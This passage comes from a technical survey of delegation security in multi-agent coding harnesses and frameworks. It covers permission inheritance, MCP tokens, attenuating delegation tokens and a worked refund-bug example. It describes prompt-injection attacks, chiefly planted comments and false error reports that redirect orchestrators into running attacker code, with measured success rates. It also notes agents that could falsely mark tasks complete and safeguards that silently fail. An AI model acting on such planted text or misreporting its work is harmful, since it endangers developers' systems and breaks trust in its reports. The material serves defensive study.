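Claude Code also checks names when one agent messages another. If a newer agent has taken a name that the sender used earlier in the conversation, it refuses to deliver the message and reports which agent now has the name. This prevents the mix-up between a finished runner and its replacement, although the check resets when the developer clears the conversation.

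### Who can define or replace a subagent

Claude Code can load subagent definitions from an organization's administrators, the command that starts the session, the project's folder, the developer's personal folder or an installed plugin. When two definitions share a name, Claude Code uses the one whose source comes first in this list, so a project's definition overrides a personal one.

A custom subagent can replace a built-in one with the same name. Claude Code's built-in Explore agent searches code and has no tools for editing or writing files. Anthropic explains how a developer can define another subagent called Explore to run searches on a cheaper model. A repository can use the same feature to supply an Explore agent that doesn't list its tools, so it would inherit the shell and the editing tools. A developer who asks Claude Code to look through a payment program might then get an agent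 with a familiar name but different instructions and more tools.

Definitions can also change during a session. Claude Code watches existing definition folders, detects an edited file within seconds, and uses it at the next delegation without a restart. A developer who downloads a colleague's changes halfway through a task may also get a new definition of the runner.

Claude Code has stricter rules for the parts of a project definition that can start other programs. It ignores hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as before each tool call) and MCP servers written into the definition until the developer has marked the folder as trusted. Before version 2.1.238, Claude Code loaded these servers without checking whether the folder was trusted.

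Anthropic's manual includes a sample database subagent with shell access and a hook that blocks commands that would change data. In an untrusted folder, the subagent still runs but the hook doesn't. On macOS and Linux, the hook also fails, without blocking anything, if its script isn't executable. In either case, the subagent has only its written instructions to stop it from changing data.

Claude Code applies a stricter rule to plugins, ignoring the hooks, MCP servers and permission mode fields in their subagent definitions. Anthropic says only that this is for security reasons. These fields would let a file from an outside publisher, which the developer might never have read, run commands, open connections or reduce the number of approvals. A developer who wants them can copy the file into a personal or project folder, which at least makes accepting them a deliberate step.

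Despite this restriction, a plugin can still provide hooks and MCP servers in separate files, which apply whenever the plugin is enabled and aren't limited to one subagent. The developer's decision to enable the plugin therefore matters more than the fields in its agents' definitions.

### How agent teams launch, communicate and approve plans

An agent team is a group of full Claude Code sessions. One session leads, and the others, called teammates, can message one another and take tasks from a shared list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page from October 2026 that covers versions up to 2.1.296, describes the feature as experimental and off by default.

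When the feature is on, any subagent that the lead launches with a name becomes a teammate, except for forks and launches that themselves request an isolated workspace. Claude Code doesn't ask the developer to confirm, and the lead may name a subagent without being told to, so a team can form when nobody asked for one. A project's settings file can also turn the feature on, even if the developer has turned it off in personal settings.

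This can undo a restriction in the subagent's definition. A definition can specify a separate copy of the repository, which would have helped with the overwriting that Sumner saw in the Bun port. But a named subagent with that setting can still become a teammate, and Anthropic's subagent page says it then works in the main session's folder.

Teammates start in the lead's permission mode, unless that mode refuses every action not approved in advance. If the lead skips all permission prompts, so does every teammate. The developer can change an individual teammate's mode after launch but can't set it at launch, so a teammate may begin with more freedom than its task requires.

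If the lead is in plan mode when it launches a teammate, the teammate starts in read-only mode and must send the lead a plan for approval. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reading it, and the teammate then leaves read-only mode and starts work. Permission prompts still apply to the teammate's edits and commands, so the developer may get to decide on each action, but neither the lead nor the developer has to review the plan as a whole.

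Messages between teammates have stricter rules. Claude Code identifies each message to the recipient as coming from another Claude session, not from the developer. A teammate can't approve another's permission prompt or get around a refusal by asking another teammate to perform the action. In auto mode, the classifier treats any claim of approval from another agent as untrusted and reviews every message before delivery. Anthropic describes this review only for auto mode.

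Each agent's mailbox is a file on the developer's computer. When Claude Code reads the file, it removes entries that don't match the message format and delivers the rest. This check confirms that an entry is readable but doesn't verify that its contents are true.

The shared task list also depends on teammates' reports. When a teammate marks a task as complete, Claude Code automatically unblocks the tasks waiting for it. If a teammate wrongly marked the refund fix as done, another could start preparing the release. A developer can write a hook that tests the work and blocks the completion if the tests fail.

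### Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode

The main comparison of other harnesses is the July 2026 source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues. It covers Codex CLI 0.144.1, Gemini CLI 0.50.0 and OpenCode 1.17.18, which differ in what a subagent receives from its parent and what stops a subagent that goes wrong.

A Codex subagent inherits its parent's sandbox and its rules on which commands may run. In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a program can do, such as which files it can write to and whether it can use the network. Because the limits don't depend on the model, they still hold if planted text has misled the subagent. When a command would need the developer's approval, a separate model session called Guardian reviews it first, and Codex treats a late or garbled answer as a refusal.

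Codex can also give a subagent the parent's whole conversation or only its most recent turns. It leaves out intermediate tool calls and reasoning but keeps the parent's final answers. If the parent read a file with a planted comment, the subagent would not receive the file's raw text, but it would still receive any final answer that repeats the comment.

Messages between Codex agents are typed as, for example, launches, follow-ups or results, so the harness can distinguish reports from instructions. For batch jobs, Codex can start one subagent for each row of a data file and require every result to follow a fixed structure. This requirement catches missing fields but not false values in a correctly structured result.

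Gemini CLI keeps a list of named agents, each with a definition that can limit its tools. The built-in generalist agent gets every registered tool and can run for up to 10 minutes or 20 turns. In the default approval mode, Gemini CLI asks the developer to approve tool calls, while another mode approves everything automatically. It also has an operating-system sandbox, with separate rules for each mode on which paths and network hosts are accessible.

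OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default. It prompts the user about access to files outside the project or files that commonly hold passwords, and when an agent appears stuck in a loop. It has no operating-system sandbox, but it parses each shell command so that a lasting approval can cover one kind of Git command without covering all of them.

An OpenCode subagent inherits its parent's prohibitions and rules on outside folders, but not the parent's other permissions. If the developer has told the parent to ask before running a certain command, the subagent may be able to run it without asking. OpenCode limits the risk by preventing subagents from launching other subagents unless someone enables it. It inserts the results of background subagents as user messages, which normally carry the developer's requests.

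Two other harnesses in the study have stricter defaults. Hermes, from Nous Research, gives a subagent only tools that its parent also has, then removes six, including those for delegating further and writing to memory. For tools, this is close to attenuation. Mistral Vibe delegates only to agent profiles marked as subagents, and the only one at the time was for exploring code.

### How far the source-code studies reach

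For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues had to rely on an unofficial, publicly circulated source snapshot from March 2026. They call this the least reproducible part of their analysis, and the product had changed considerably by July. One difference that matters for security is that the snapshot automatically refused permission requests from background subagents, whereas the version described in the November manual passes them to the developer. The public documentation is therefore the better guide to current behavior, although it doesn't show how the program works internally.

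Rombaut's April 2026 study examines thirteen open-source agents, each at an exact version of its code. It excludes Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it without its source, and CrewAI and MetaGPT because they are mainly systems for coordinating agents. The study therefore offers little evidence on the trust rules of the best-known multi-agent products.

The two studies seem to disagree about isolation. Rombaut lists command isolation among the features on which designs have converged, whereas Barbaste and colleagues found that safety measures varied more than almost anything else. This may be because their samples differ. Many of Rombaut's agents exist mainly to solve benchmark problems automatically, while most of the harnesses in the later study are products that people run on their own computers. Barbaste and colleagues also examined permissions in more detail, so the comparison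 of inherited authority relies mostly on their work.

Both sets of defaults belong to harnesses, not to orchestration frameworks. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses runs its agents on such a framework. They searched roughly four million lines of code for LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and about a dozen similar libraries, checking each program's dependency list and the imports in its source, once in the spring and again in July. Even Gemini CLI didn't use Google's own two frameworks, Genkit and the Agent Development Kit (ADK).

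Aider and OpenCode were borderline cases. Aider can install the LlamaIndex framework to answer questions about its own manual, and OpenCode uses an outside library to communicate with model providers, but neither library runs the agents. The search could have missed a private copy of a framework, or code that a program loads only while running.

Harness makers are also blurring the distinction between the two kinds of software by offering their programs as libraries. Anthropic provides Claude Code's tools and agent loop as the Claude Agent SDK. Omnigent, the Databricks program that coordinates other harnesses, depends on that library and on OpenAI's Agents SDK. A harness's default settings can therefore apply in products whose users have never opened the harness.

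### What LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen leave to developers

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined what three frameworks and MCP do to contain a misled agent. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and consider a system secure only if the agent still can't do more than someone explicitly authorized it to do.

Their four threats are easiest to see in the refund example:

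- **Confused deputy:** A planted comment persuades the runner to publish a release, using a key it legitimately holds for another purpose.
- **Stolen credentials:** An attacker copies that key and uses it from another computer.
- **Privilege escalation:** Planted text leads the patcher to use a tool or permission that its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised subagent:** An attacker takes over the reader, which can do far more damage if it holds all of the developer's permissions.

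Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these threats and assess the default settings of LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13, AutoGen 0.7.5 and the MCP authorization rules of July 28, 2026.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | No | In part |
| Each hand-off can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A stolen credential is useless to another program | No | In part |
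| Credentials expire soon | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Disputed |
| Withdrawn authority stops working promptly | No | Disputed |
| A tamper-evident log links each action to its chain of delegation | No | Disputed |
| Software outside the model decides what it may do | No | In part |

The paper contradicts itself on three of the MCP entries. Its comparison of frameworks gives MCP partial credit for changing keys and withdrawing authority but none for logging, while its comparison of security standards does the reverse. The two comparisons agree on the other five requirements.

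The evidence behind the scores also varies. For LangGraph, Dantuluri and Sundi built a working program and replaced the model with a script that requested actions outside its task, which LangGraph carried out. Using a script isolates the framework's behavior from the model's, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would make such a request. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that executes tools but didn't run an attack, and for MCP they read the specification. The LangGraph result is the most direct of the four because it came from a running program, and a program can differ from its specification.

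Dantuluri and Sundi also built a typical agent system, in which every agent shares one broad credential and the model decides what is allowed. It failed against all four threats, which was certain because they had left out all eight protections. The test therefore illustrates the problem but adds no evidence about any product.

Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling what AI agents may do that, by their account, meets all eight requirements. Their list of requirements and the authorization broker they propose as a remedy therefore deserve some caution. Their main finding about frameworks has some outside support. They cite a separate audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, which found that none of them checks the specific values in a model's tool calls by default.

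None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks, so a score of zero out of eight doesn't mean the frameworks are defective. But applications built with them may need those checks. A developer who assembles a refund team in CrewAI and adds no controls should expect the runner to carry out whatever tool call its model produces.

The score also shouldn't be extended to other frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi didn't examine OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK or Microsoft's Agent Framework, and their AutoGen result covers only version 0.7.5.

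### What MCP and A2A check

MCP connects an agent to a server that provides tools, such as one for the company's issue tracker. Its authorization rules build on OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. The agent presents a token, a kind of digital pass, and the server checks whether it is valid. This check runs outside the model, so persuasive text can't change the result. Each token also specifies which server it is for, so a stolen token for the issue tracker shouldn't work on the server that publishes releases.

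MCP's rules are much less detailed about what happens once several agents share that access. Dantuluri and Sundi found no way in the rules to narrow a token's permissions at each hand-off or to record the chain of agents behind a request. If an orchestrator that can read and close issues passes its token to an agent meant only to read them, that agent can close them too. The server would accept the request because the token is valid. For the same reason, it can't stop a confused deputy, which uses a genuine token for the wrong purpose.

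Other standards could fill some of these gaps. OAuth Token Exchange can record that one party is acting for another. Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but can't remove any. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity and replaces its keys automatically. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and found that none covered all eight requirements alone. They also found no established way of combining them for chains of agents, although this rests on their own reading of each specification.

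As Barbaste and colleagues describe it, A2A lets one agent program find another, authenticate to it and exchange messages with it, possibly across different companies and computers. Of the eleven harnesses, only Gemini CLI implemented it, in an experimental module that lets a remote orchestrator direct a copy of Gemini CLI on someone's machine.

Authentication helps establish which agent is at the other end, but it can't show that the agent's report is true or that the developer wanted the task it requests. Gemini CLI also puts local and remote agents behind the same interface. This is convenient for programmers, but an orchestrator could receive a report from another company's agent in much the same form as one from its own subagent. Barbaste and colleagues consider A2A an unproven bet, and Dantuluri and Sundi left it out of their nine standards.

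### Defaults compared

The table shows how each system treats the four things a delegating system may accept without checking. A dash means the sources describe no check of that kind.

| System | Instructions | Reports | Identity | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | Followed as normal task direction, but can't count as the developer's approval | Labelled and scanned for imitation, with facts unchecked | Names checked within a conversation; a project can replace a built-in agent | Tools inherited unless restricted; a definition can sometimes loosen the mode |
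| Claude Code agent teams, October 2026 | Labelled as coming from another session; plans approved without review | A task marked complete releases the next one | Names assigned by the lead | Lead's mode, with one exception |
| Codex CLI 0.144.1 | Typed messages | Typed results, with a fixed structure in batch jobs | Harness records parent and child | Parent's sandbox and command rules |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | – | Same interface for local and remote agents | List of named agents, with A2A for remote ones | Set for each agent; the generalist gets every tool |
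| OpenCode 1.17.18 | – | Background results arrive as user messages | Each session records its parent | Parent's prohibitions inherited; most project actions allowed |
| LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | – | – | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Token names the server it is for | Server checks the token, but hand-offs don't narrow it |
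| A2A | – | – | Agents authenticate to one another | – |

The documentation and source code give the most attention to permissions and the least to whether reports are true. This is partly because a program can check a command against a rule, whereas checking a report often means redoing some of the work. Rerunning the refund test is easy, but confirming that the reader found every relevant file could take as long as the original search.

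### From defaults to real deployments

Some organizations change the defaults substantially. In Claude Code, administrators can impose their own subagent definitions and forbid particular tools. In Codex, companies can set limits that individual developers can't relax. The manuals list these options but not how many customers use them. A study of 2,926 GitHub repositories, cited by Rombaut, found that developers rarely used advanced features such as subagent configurations. They may accept the defaults or seldom use subagents, and files in public repositories can't show which controls a company applies centrally.

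Deployments can also be weaker than the documents suggest, since a specification that requires servers to check tokens doesn't ensure that their owners implement the check correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

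The same version of a product may behave differently over time. OpenAI sends Codex some of its prompts and settings from a central catalog, including which set of multi-agent tools each model uses. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI can change these without releasing a new version of Codex. Two developers using the same version a month apart could therefore see different delegation behavior, and neither would find the reason in their copy of the source code.

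## Formal analysis: when a delegation chain enlarges the attack surface and when it shrinks it

An attack surface is the set of openings through which an outsider can influence a system. A simple way to measure it for AI agents is to count pairs, each made up of an untrusted source, such as a web page or an outside contributor's file, and an action that text from the source could trigger. Delegation shrinks the count when the agents that read untrusted material can do little else. It enlarges the count when each new agent adds sources and actions that the rest of the group can reach.

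### Counting sources and actions

Suppose a single agent reads 5 untrusted sources and can take 20 actions. Any source could trigger any action, so there are 5 × 20 = 100 source-action pairs. A developer then splits the work between two subagents. A reader gets the 5 sources and 4 actions, such as searching and opening files. A patcher gets the other 16 actions and no untrusted sources. This leaves 5 × 4 + 0 × 16 = 20 pairs.

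This result depends on what the orchestrator passes to the patcher. If it copies the reader's reports freely into the patcher's instructions, text from all 5 sources can reach the patcher too. That restores the missing 5 × 16 = 80 pairs and brings the total back to 100. If the orchestrator relays text from only one of the sources, the total is 20 + 16 = 36.

In general, a pair belongs to the attack surface if at least one agent both receives text from the source and can take the action:

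attack surface = (R₁ × P₁) ∪ (R₂ × P₂) ∪ … ∪ (Rₙ × Pₙ)

Here Rᵢ is the set of untrusted sources whose text reaches agent i, directly or through other agents, and Pᵢ is the set of actions that agent i can take. The union counts each source-action pair once, even if several agents share it. A designer can shrink the surface by limiting either the text that reaches an agent or the actions it can take.

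*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the attack surface as growing with the product, rather than the sum, of what an agent adds, such as tools, memory and channels to other agents. The pair count grows this way in a group that relays text freely, where adding a web researcher with one new source and two new actions raises the total from 100 to 6 × 22 = 132. In the separated group, the same agent adds only 1 × 2 pairs, which raises the total from 20 to 22.

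The count treats all pairs as equally serious, although publishing a release can do far more damage than opening a file. It also misses harm that takes more than one action. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email. Neither permission is alarming alone, but together they allow a leak. Twenty actions form 190 two-action combinations. Muruaga proposes a list of prohibited combinations and a program outside the model that checks each request against every earlier action in the session. The check has to cover the whole session because one subagent could read the document and another could send the email. It can stop only the combinations on the list.

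*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, describes how a document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The patcher's count is therefore zero only if its stored notes are clean as well as its current instructions.

### Larger groups and shared failures

Agents that communicate only through an orchestrator need fewer links than peers that can all message one another, and the gap widens as the number of agents grows. An orchestrator with nine subagents has a link to and from each one, or 18 directed links in total, while ten peers have 10 × 9 = 90. For n agents in total, the formulas are 2(n − 1) with an orchestrator and n(n − 1) as peers, so 20 agents would have 38 and 380 links respectively.

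Planted text can cross any of these links. With an orchestrator, a misled subagent can reach the other eight subagents only if the orchestrator relays its text, whereas a misled peer can write to all nine others directly. The orchestrator is also a convenient place to inspect messages. But an orchestrator misled by planted text can send bad instructions to every subagent.

More subagents also mean more chances for an attack to succeed. If each one independently has probability p of following planted text during a job, the chance that at least one of n does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 2%. Its last column assumes that a quarter of these injections also get past the orchestrator, which reduces p to 0.5%. Both rates are illustrative, not measured.

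| Subagents | At least one follows planted text | At least one injection also passes the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 11.8% |

An orchestrator that stops three-quarters of injections still leaves the group of 25 at greater risk than five subagents with no such protection.

Real agents are unlikely to fail independently. Subagents often run the same model, so wording that misleads one may mislead the others, and they may read the same file. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared file contains planted text, and each agent that reads such text has a 20% chance of following it. Each agent's overall risk is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 25 agents follows the text is about 10%, compared with 39.7% if they failed independently. When the planted text is present, however, an average of five agents follow it.

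This matters for review because a writer and a reviewer with independent 2% risks of failure both fail 0.04% of the time. In the shared-file example, both fail 0.4% of the time, ten times as often. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, identify shared memory and shared context as ways for one agent to influence another's reasoning. They built their list of threats by prompting a generative model and having experts review the output, so the list supports the mechanism but not any particular rate.

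### Shared credentials and narrowing grants

Separating the reader from the patcher also requires giving each its own authority. A bearer credential works for whoever presents it. If the orchestrator gives its own credential to every subagent, a reader able to use it can take all 20 actions, and the total returns to 100 pairs even if no report reaches the patcher.

The alternative is a grant that narrows at each hand-off. In the refund example, the orchestrator's authority A₁ could cover reading the project, editing the refund file and its tests, and running the tests. The patcher's authority A₂ could cover reading and editing the refund file, and a helper's authority A₃ only reading it. Attenuation requires

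A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't enforce this by default. In a simulation by Dantuluri and Sundi, a compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 possible actions with a shared credential but an average of 1.5 with a narrowed one.

Narrowing a subagent's grant helps even when the orchestrator relays text freely. If the patcher's grant for one task covers only 3 of its 16 actions, the two subagents have 5 × (4 + 3) = 35 pairs between them instead of 5 × (4 + 16) = 100.

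Software outside the model can calculate each grant of permissions. In Muruaga's design, a subagent receives only the permissions that appear in both its parent's grant and the list for its own role. It also inherits all its parent's prohibited combinations and may be given more.

Muruaga also proves that the set of resources an agent can reach can't grow from one hop to the next. Each resource has a damage rating between 0 and 1, and the session has a damage budget. An agent can reach a resource only if it is in the agent's grant and its rating fits within the remaining budget. The grant can't widen, and the remaining budget can't grow because a subagent inherits what its parent has already used and can't raise the limit.

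For example, suppose the limit is 1.0 and the orchestrator has used 0.6. It can't run a release script rated 0.5 because only 0.4 remains, but a subagent that started with a fresh budget could. Narrowing the list of permissions is therefore not enough when a system also relies on running totals.

The proof covers a single chain, but orchestrators usually have several subagents. An orchestrator allowed to publish one release could allow each of two subagents to publish one. Neither subagent would have broader permission than the orchestrator, but together they could publish two releases. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, make the same point with purchases. In their model, before an agent acts, it must reserve part of a shared allowance in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. They specify this model but don't measure it in a deployed system.

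### What existing standards contribute

OAuth Token Exchange, macaroons, sender-bound tokens and workload identity each cover part of what a narrowing grant needs.

| Mechanism | Contribution | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Replaces a token with one for the next agent, which can have fewer permissions and name who is acting for whom | Proof that authority narrowed at every hop |
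| Macaroons | Let any holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove | Public verification, and proof that the presenter is the intended holder |
| Sender-bound tokens | Make a stolen token useless without its holder's private key | Narrower permissions |
| Workload identity | Gives each running agent an identifier that others can verify, with short-lived credentials | Rules on what the agent may do |

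*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the first of these. An agent sends its token to an authorization server and receives another for the next step. The new token can list earlier agents in the chain, but only for information. A service that receives the token must base its access decision on the current agent and the token's main fields.

Accounts of Token Exchange differ on how well it narrows authority. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, describes the authorization server as enforcing the reduction in scope. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that a client may request and receive more authority than an earlier agent in the chain held. Whether authority narrows therefore depends on the server's policy, and a later service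 can't use the token to check each reduction for itself. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different token for agents, adds that the holder of a plain OAuth token can't narrow it without the server.

Macaroons let the holder do this. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built them from a chain of HMACs, codes that only someone with the right secret key can compute. The issuer starts with a secret key k and computes

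s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier), then sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ).

To add a restriction, the holder uses the current code as the key to compute the next one and passes on only the new code. The orchestrator could add "refund file only" before giving the macaroon to the patcher. The patcher can add "read only" for its helper, but it can't remove the orchestrator's restriction because it can't recover the earlier code.

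The service that checks a macaroon needs the secret k to recompute the chain, and anyone with k can also create new macaroons. This is acceptable within one company but awkward between companies that don't trust one another. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons for simple cases where a single organization trusts every service that checks them.

Sender-bound tokens address theft by requiring the holder to prove that it has a private key, either with a signed message (DPoP) or while setting up the connection (mutual TLS). Dantuluri and Sundi found that an attacker who could present the victim's identity could still use a stolen token, so the protection depends on how strong the proof of identity is.

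Workload identity supplies that proof by treating each agent as a running program with its own identifier. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends such identifiers and advises against fixed API keys, which usually last a long time and don't show who is using them. It also requires the harness to keep credentials away from the language model, because planted text could otherwise cause the model to reveal them.

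To combine these parts, a system would issue a short-lived token at each hand-off, narrower in scope than its parent and bound to the recipient, and a program outside the model would check it. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard method for doing this, and *AI Identity* (2026) likewise reports that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically.

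### What the current drafts add

In 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, was discussing several proposals for agents. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months, and individuals can submit them without the IETF's endorsement. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further than most. An IETF working group adopted it and, by September 2026, had replaced it with its own draft. It mainly explains how to combine existing standards.

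Several drafts focus on recording who began a request and which agents handled it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) passes the identities of the user and the calling program through a series of services inside one trusted domain. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would replace the token each time one agent hands over to another, while keeping the original identities. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for extending and validating the list of agents. As Muruaga points out, recording a chain doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. Even a perfect list could show that five agents all held permission to publish a release.

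Niyikiza's draft and Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, focus on narrowing. Both let an agent create a narrower token for another agent without contacting the authorization server. In Asor's version, when the helper tries to read the refund file, the service protecting the file receives the whole chain of tokens and makes these checks:

1. Every signature is valid, and the first token comes from an issuer that the service trusts.
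2. Each token contains a digital fingerprint of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a different chain.
3. The chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. Each token's permissions fit within its parent's, and it expires no later.
5. The helper has the private key that matches the last token.
6. No token in the chain appears on the service's list of revoked tokens.
7. The last token permits reading the refund file.

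A failure at any step blocks the action. The permission comparison treats a missing limit as unlimited, so if the patcher's token allows at most ten edits and the helper's token sets no limit, the helper's token fails. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a separate research design, also checks every hop from the last grant back to the first and does not reuse an earlier finding that a grant was valid.

The fingerprint in step 2 keeps a token tied to the right task. Suppose the orchestrator holds one token for the refund fix and another for preparing a release, and both allow reading the same file. Without the fingerprint, someone could present the patcher's refund token as part of the release job. Every permission would still fit within its supposed parent's, but the record would link the action to the wrong task.

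A service that checks tokens without contacting a server may accept a revoked token until it downloads the latest revocation list, so both drafts recommend short token lifetimes. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes real-time revocation that spreads down the chain, which Asor describes as an online complement to offline checking. Designers have to choose between fast revocation and a system that still works when the server is unreachable.

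Narrowing also protects less against agents near the top of a chain. The orchestrator keeps its broader token after creating the patcher's, so an attacker who controls the orchestrator has all of A₁. Asor's token format limits how deep a chain can go but not how many subagents one parent can launch. Niyikiza adds that a misled agent in the middle can narrow a grant in a way that suits the attacker. For instance, it could give a helper permission to change only the release script, and the grant would pass every check if the agent's own authority included that script.

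Neither design is a finished standard. Tenuo, where Niyikiza works, has a reference implementation, but formal verification of the draft's rules for comparing permissions was still in progress in June 2026. Delegation between companies is even less settled. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and few hand-offs.

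### What a valid chain leaves unproved

Suppose a planted comment leads the orchestrator to decide that the payment program should round every refund up. The orchestrator gives the patcher a token for only the refund file, and the patcher makes the change. Every signature is genuine and every grant is narrower than the last. The chain proves that the developer delegated to the orchestrator and the orchestrator to the patcher, but not that the developer wanted refunds rounded up.

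Niyikiza lists this among the threats that tokens don't stop, because a token doesn't control which permitted actions an agent chooses, in what order or how often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the final request as carrying the chain's apparent authority whether or not its origin was legitimate. An O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a delegation token, treats purpose as a separate requirement from identity and narrowing. Reading a financial report to summarize it for an executive requires the same permission as reading it to send figures to an outside charting service.

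Part of the difficulty is turning a request into permissions. Wei and Xiong trace how an instruction to send a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending email. The mail service checks only whether the credential is valid. Each check succeeds, but none limits the email to that summary or to Alice. Kasselman and colleagues leave how to translate an agent's mission into permissions outside the scope of their draft. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a program to check agents' actions, but its guarantees hold only if the policy faithfully represents what the user intended.

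A grant can also fit an agent's plan exactly and still be too broad. An orchestrator could diagnose the refund error by reading the logs locally or by sending them to an outside analysis service. A grant containing only permission to disclose the logs would be the minimum for the second plan. Wei and Xiong therefore argue that designers should compare whole plans before deciding which permissions a task needs.

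Asking the developer to approve the action can help, but the approval has to cover what the agents will actually do. Nguyen and colleagues describe a prompt that shows the first agent's general aim but hides the database changes and payments that other agents will make. Kasselman and colleagues don't count a click in the agent's own interface as authorization unless it is linked to a grant that the authorization server can verify.

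Muruaga adds a separate check on intent. Before the agents start, the person or program that opens the session declares the objective, the resources and types of action it should involve, and anything the agents must leave alone. Software outside the model then checks each action against both the declaration and the agent's permissions. For the refund fix, the declaration could allow edits to the refund file and rule out the release script, even if the developer's session permits both. This would block the agents from publishing a release, but the harmful rounding change would pass because it edits an allowed file. In Muruaga's tests, some harmful actions also matched the declared task closely enough to get through.

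## Experiments on false reports and false identities

An orchestrator can call the wrong agent for the wrong reason even when every permission granted in the delegation chain is valid. Experiments since 2025 have caused this mistake by giving the orchestrator a false progress report, or by giving a subagent a name that leads the orchestrator to trust it more than the quality of its answers justifies.

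### How a false report redirects the next call

Triedman and colleagues first described control-flow hijacking in March 2025. The attack works through status reports, which are metadata that influences which agent an orchestrator calls next. Orchestrators have to act on these reports because files sometimes do go missing and programs sometimes fail.

Suppose an outside contributor adds a file to the payment program, and its contents imitate an error message saying that the file is readable only after someone runs it. The reader opens the file, mistakes the text for a real failure and passes it to the orchestrator as a status report. The orchestrator then calls the runner, which has a permission the reader lacks, and the runner executes the attacker's code. Neither subagent is malicious, since the reader reports what it saw and the runner does what the orchestrator asked.

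Many older injection templates tell an agent to drop its task and do something else. A false error instead offers a way to finish the task, which may be why it worked so much better in the experiments.

### The first experiments, on models from 2024

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. They ran AutoGen with three kinds of orchestration: Magentic-One, which keeps a task ledger; Selector, which chooses the next agent without a ledger; and a fixed rotation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. For each kind of input, they ran every pairing of model and orchestrator 60 times, with ten runs for each combination of three styles of false error and two phrasings of the user's request.

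The malicious program would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer. To count successes safely, the researchers changed the code-running agent to write a unique marker instead of running the program.

In the main test, a web page led the agents to download a file and execute it. The researchers compared this with three older injection templates and with a user who directly asked for the harmful action.

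| Orchestrator | False report through a web page | Older injection templates | Direct request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

A model's refusal of a direct request poorly predicted what a group of agents using that model would do. GPT-4o never carried out the direct request, yet the false report succeeded in 58% to 90% of its runs, depending on the orchestrator. Success rates for individual pairings of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen's fixed rotation. The averages in the table are approximate, because several are lower than the plain average of the model rates printed beside them. The plain averages range from about 49% to 77%.

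In the fixed rotation, no report can change which agent comes next. The rotation still failed to stop the attack, probably because the code-running agent gets a turn in every cycle and can see part of what the others wrote. A fixed order therefore offers little protection if an agent with dangerous tools still reads the false report.

Success rates also varied with the type of input. A malicious local file succeeded 58% to 77% of the time in AutoGen and CrewAI but only 3% of the time in MetaGPT. When a single web page held both the false report and the program, AutoGen's rates fell to around 20%. A screenshot of the main attack page, with no machine-readable text, succeeded in 27% to 36% of AutoGen runs, so a filter that scans only a page's text would miss some attacks.

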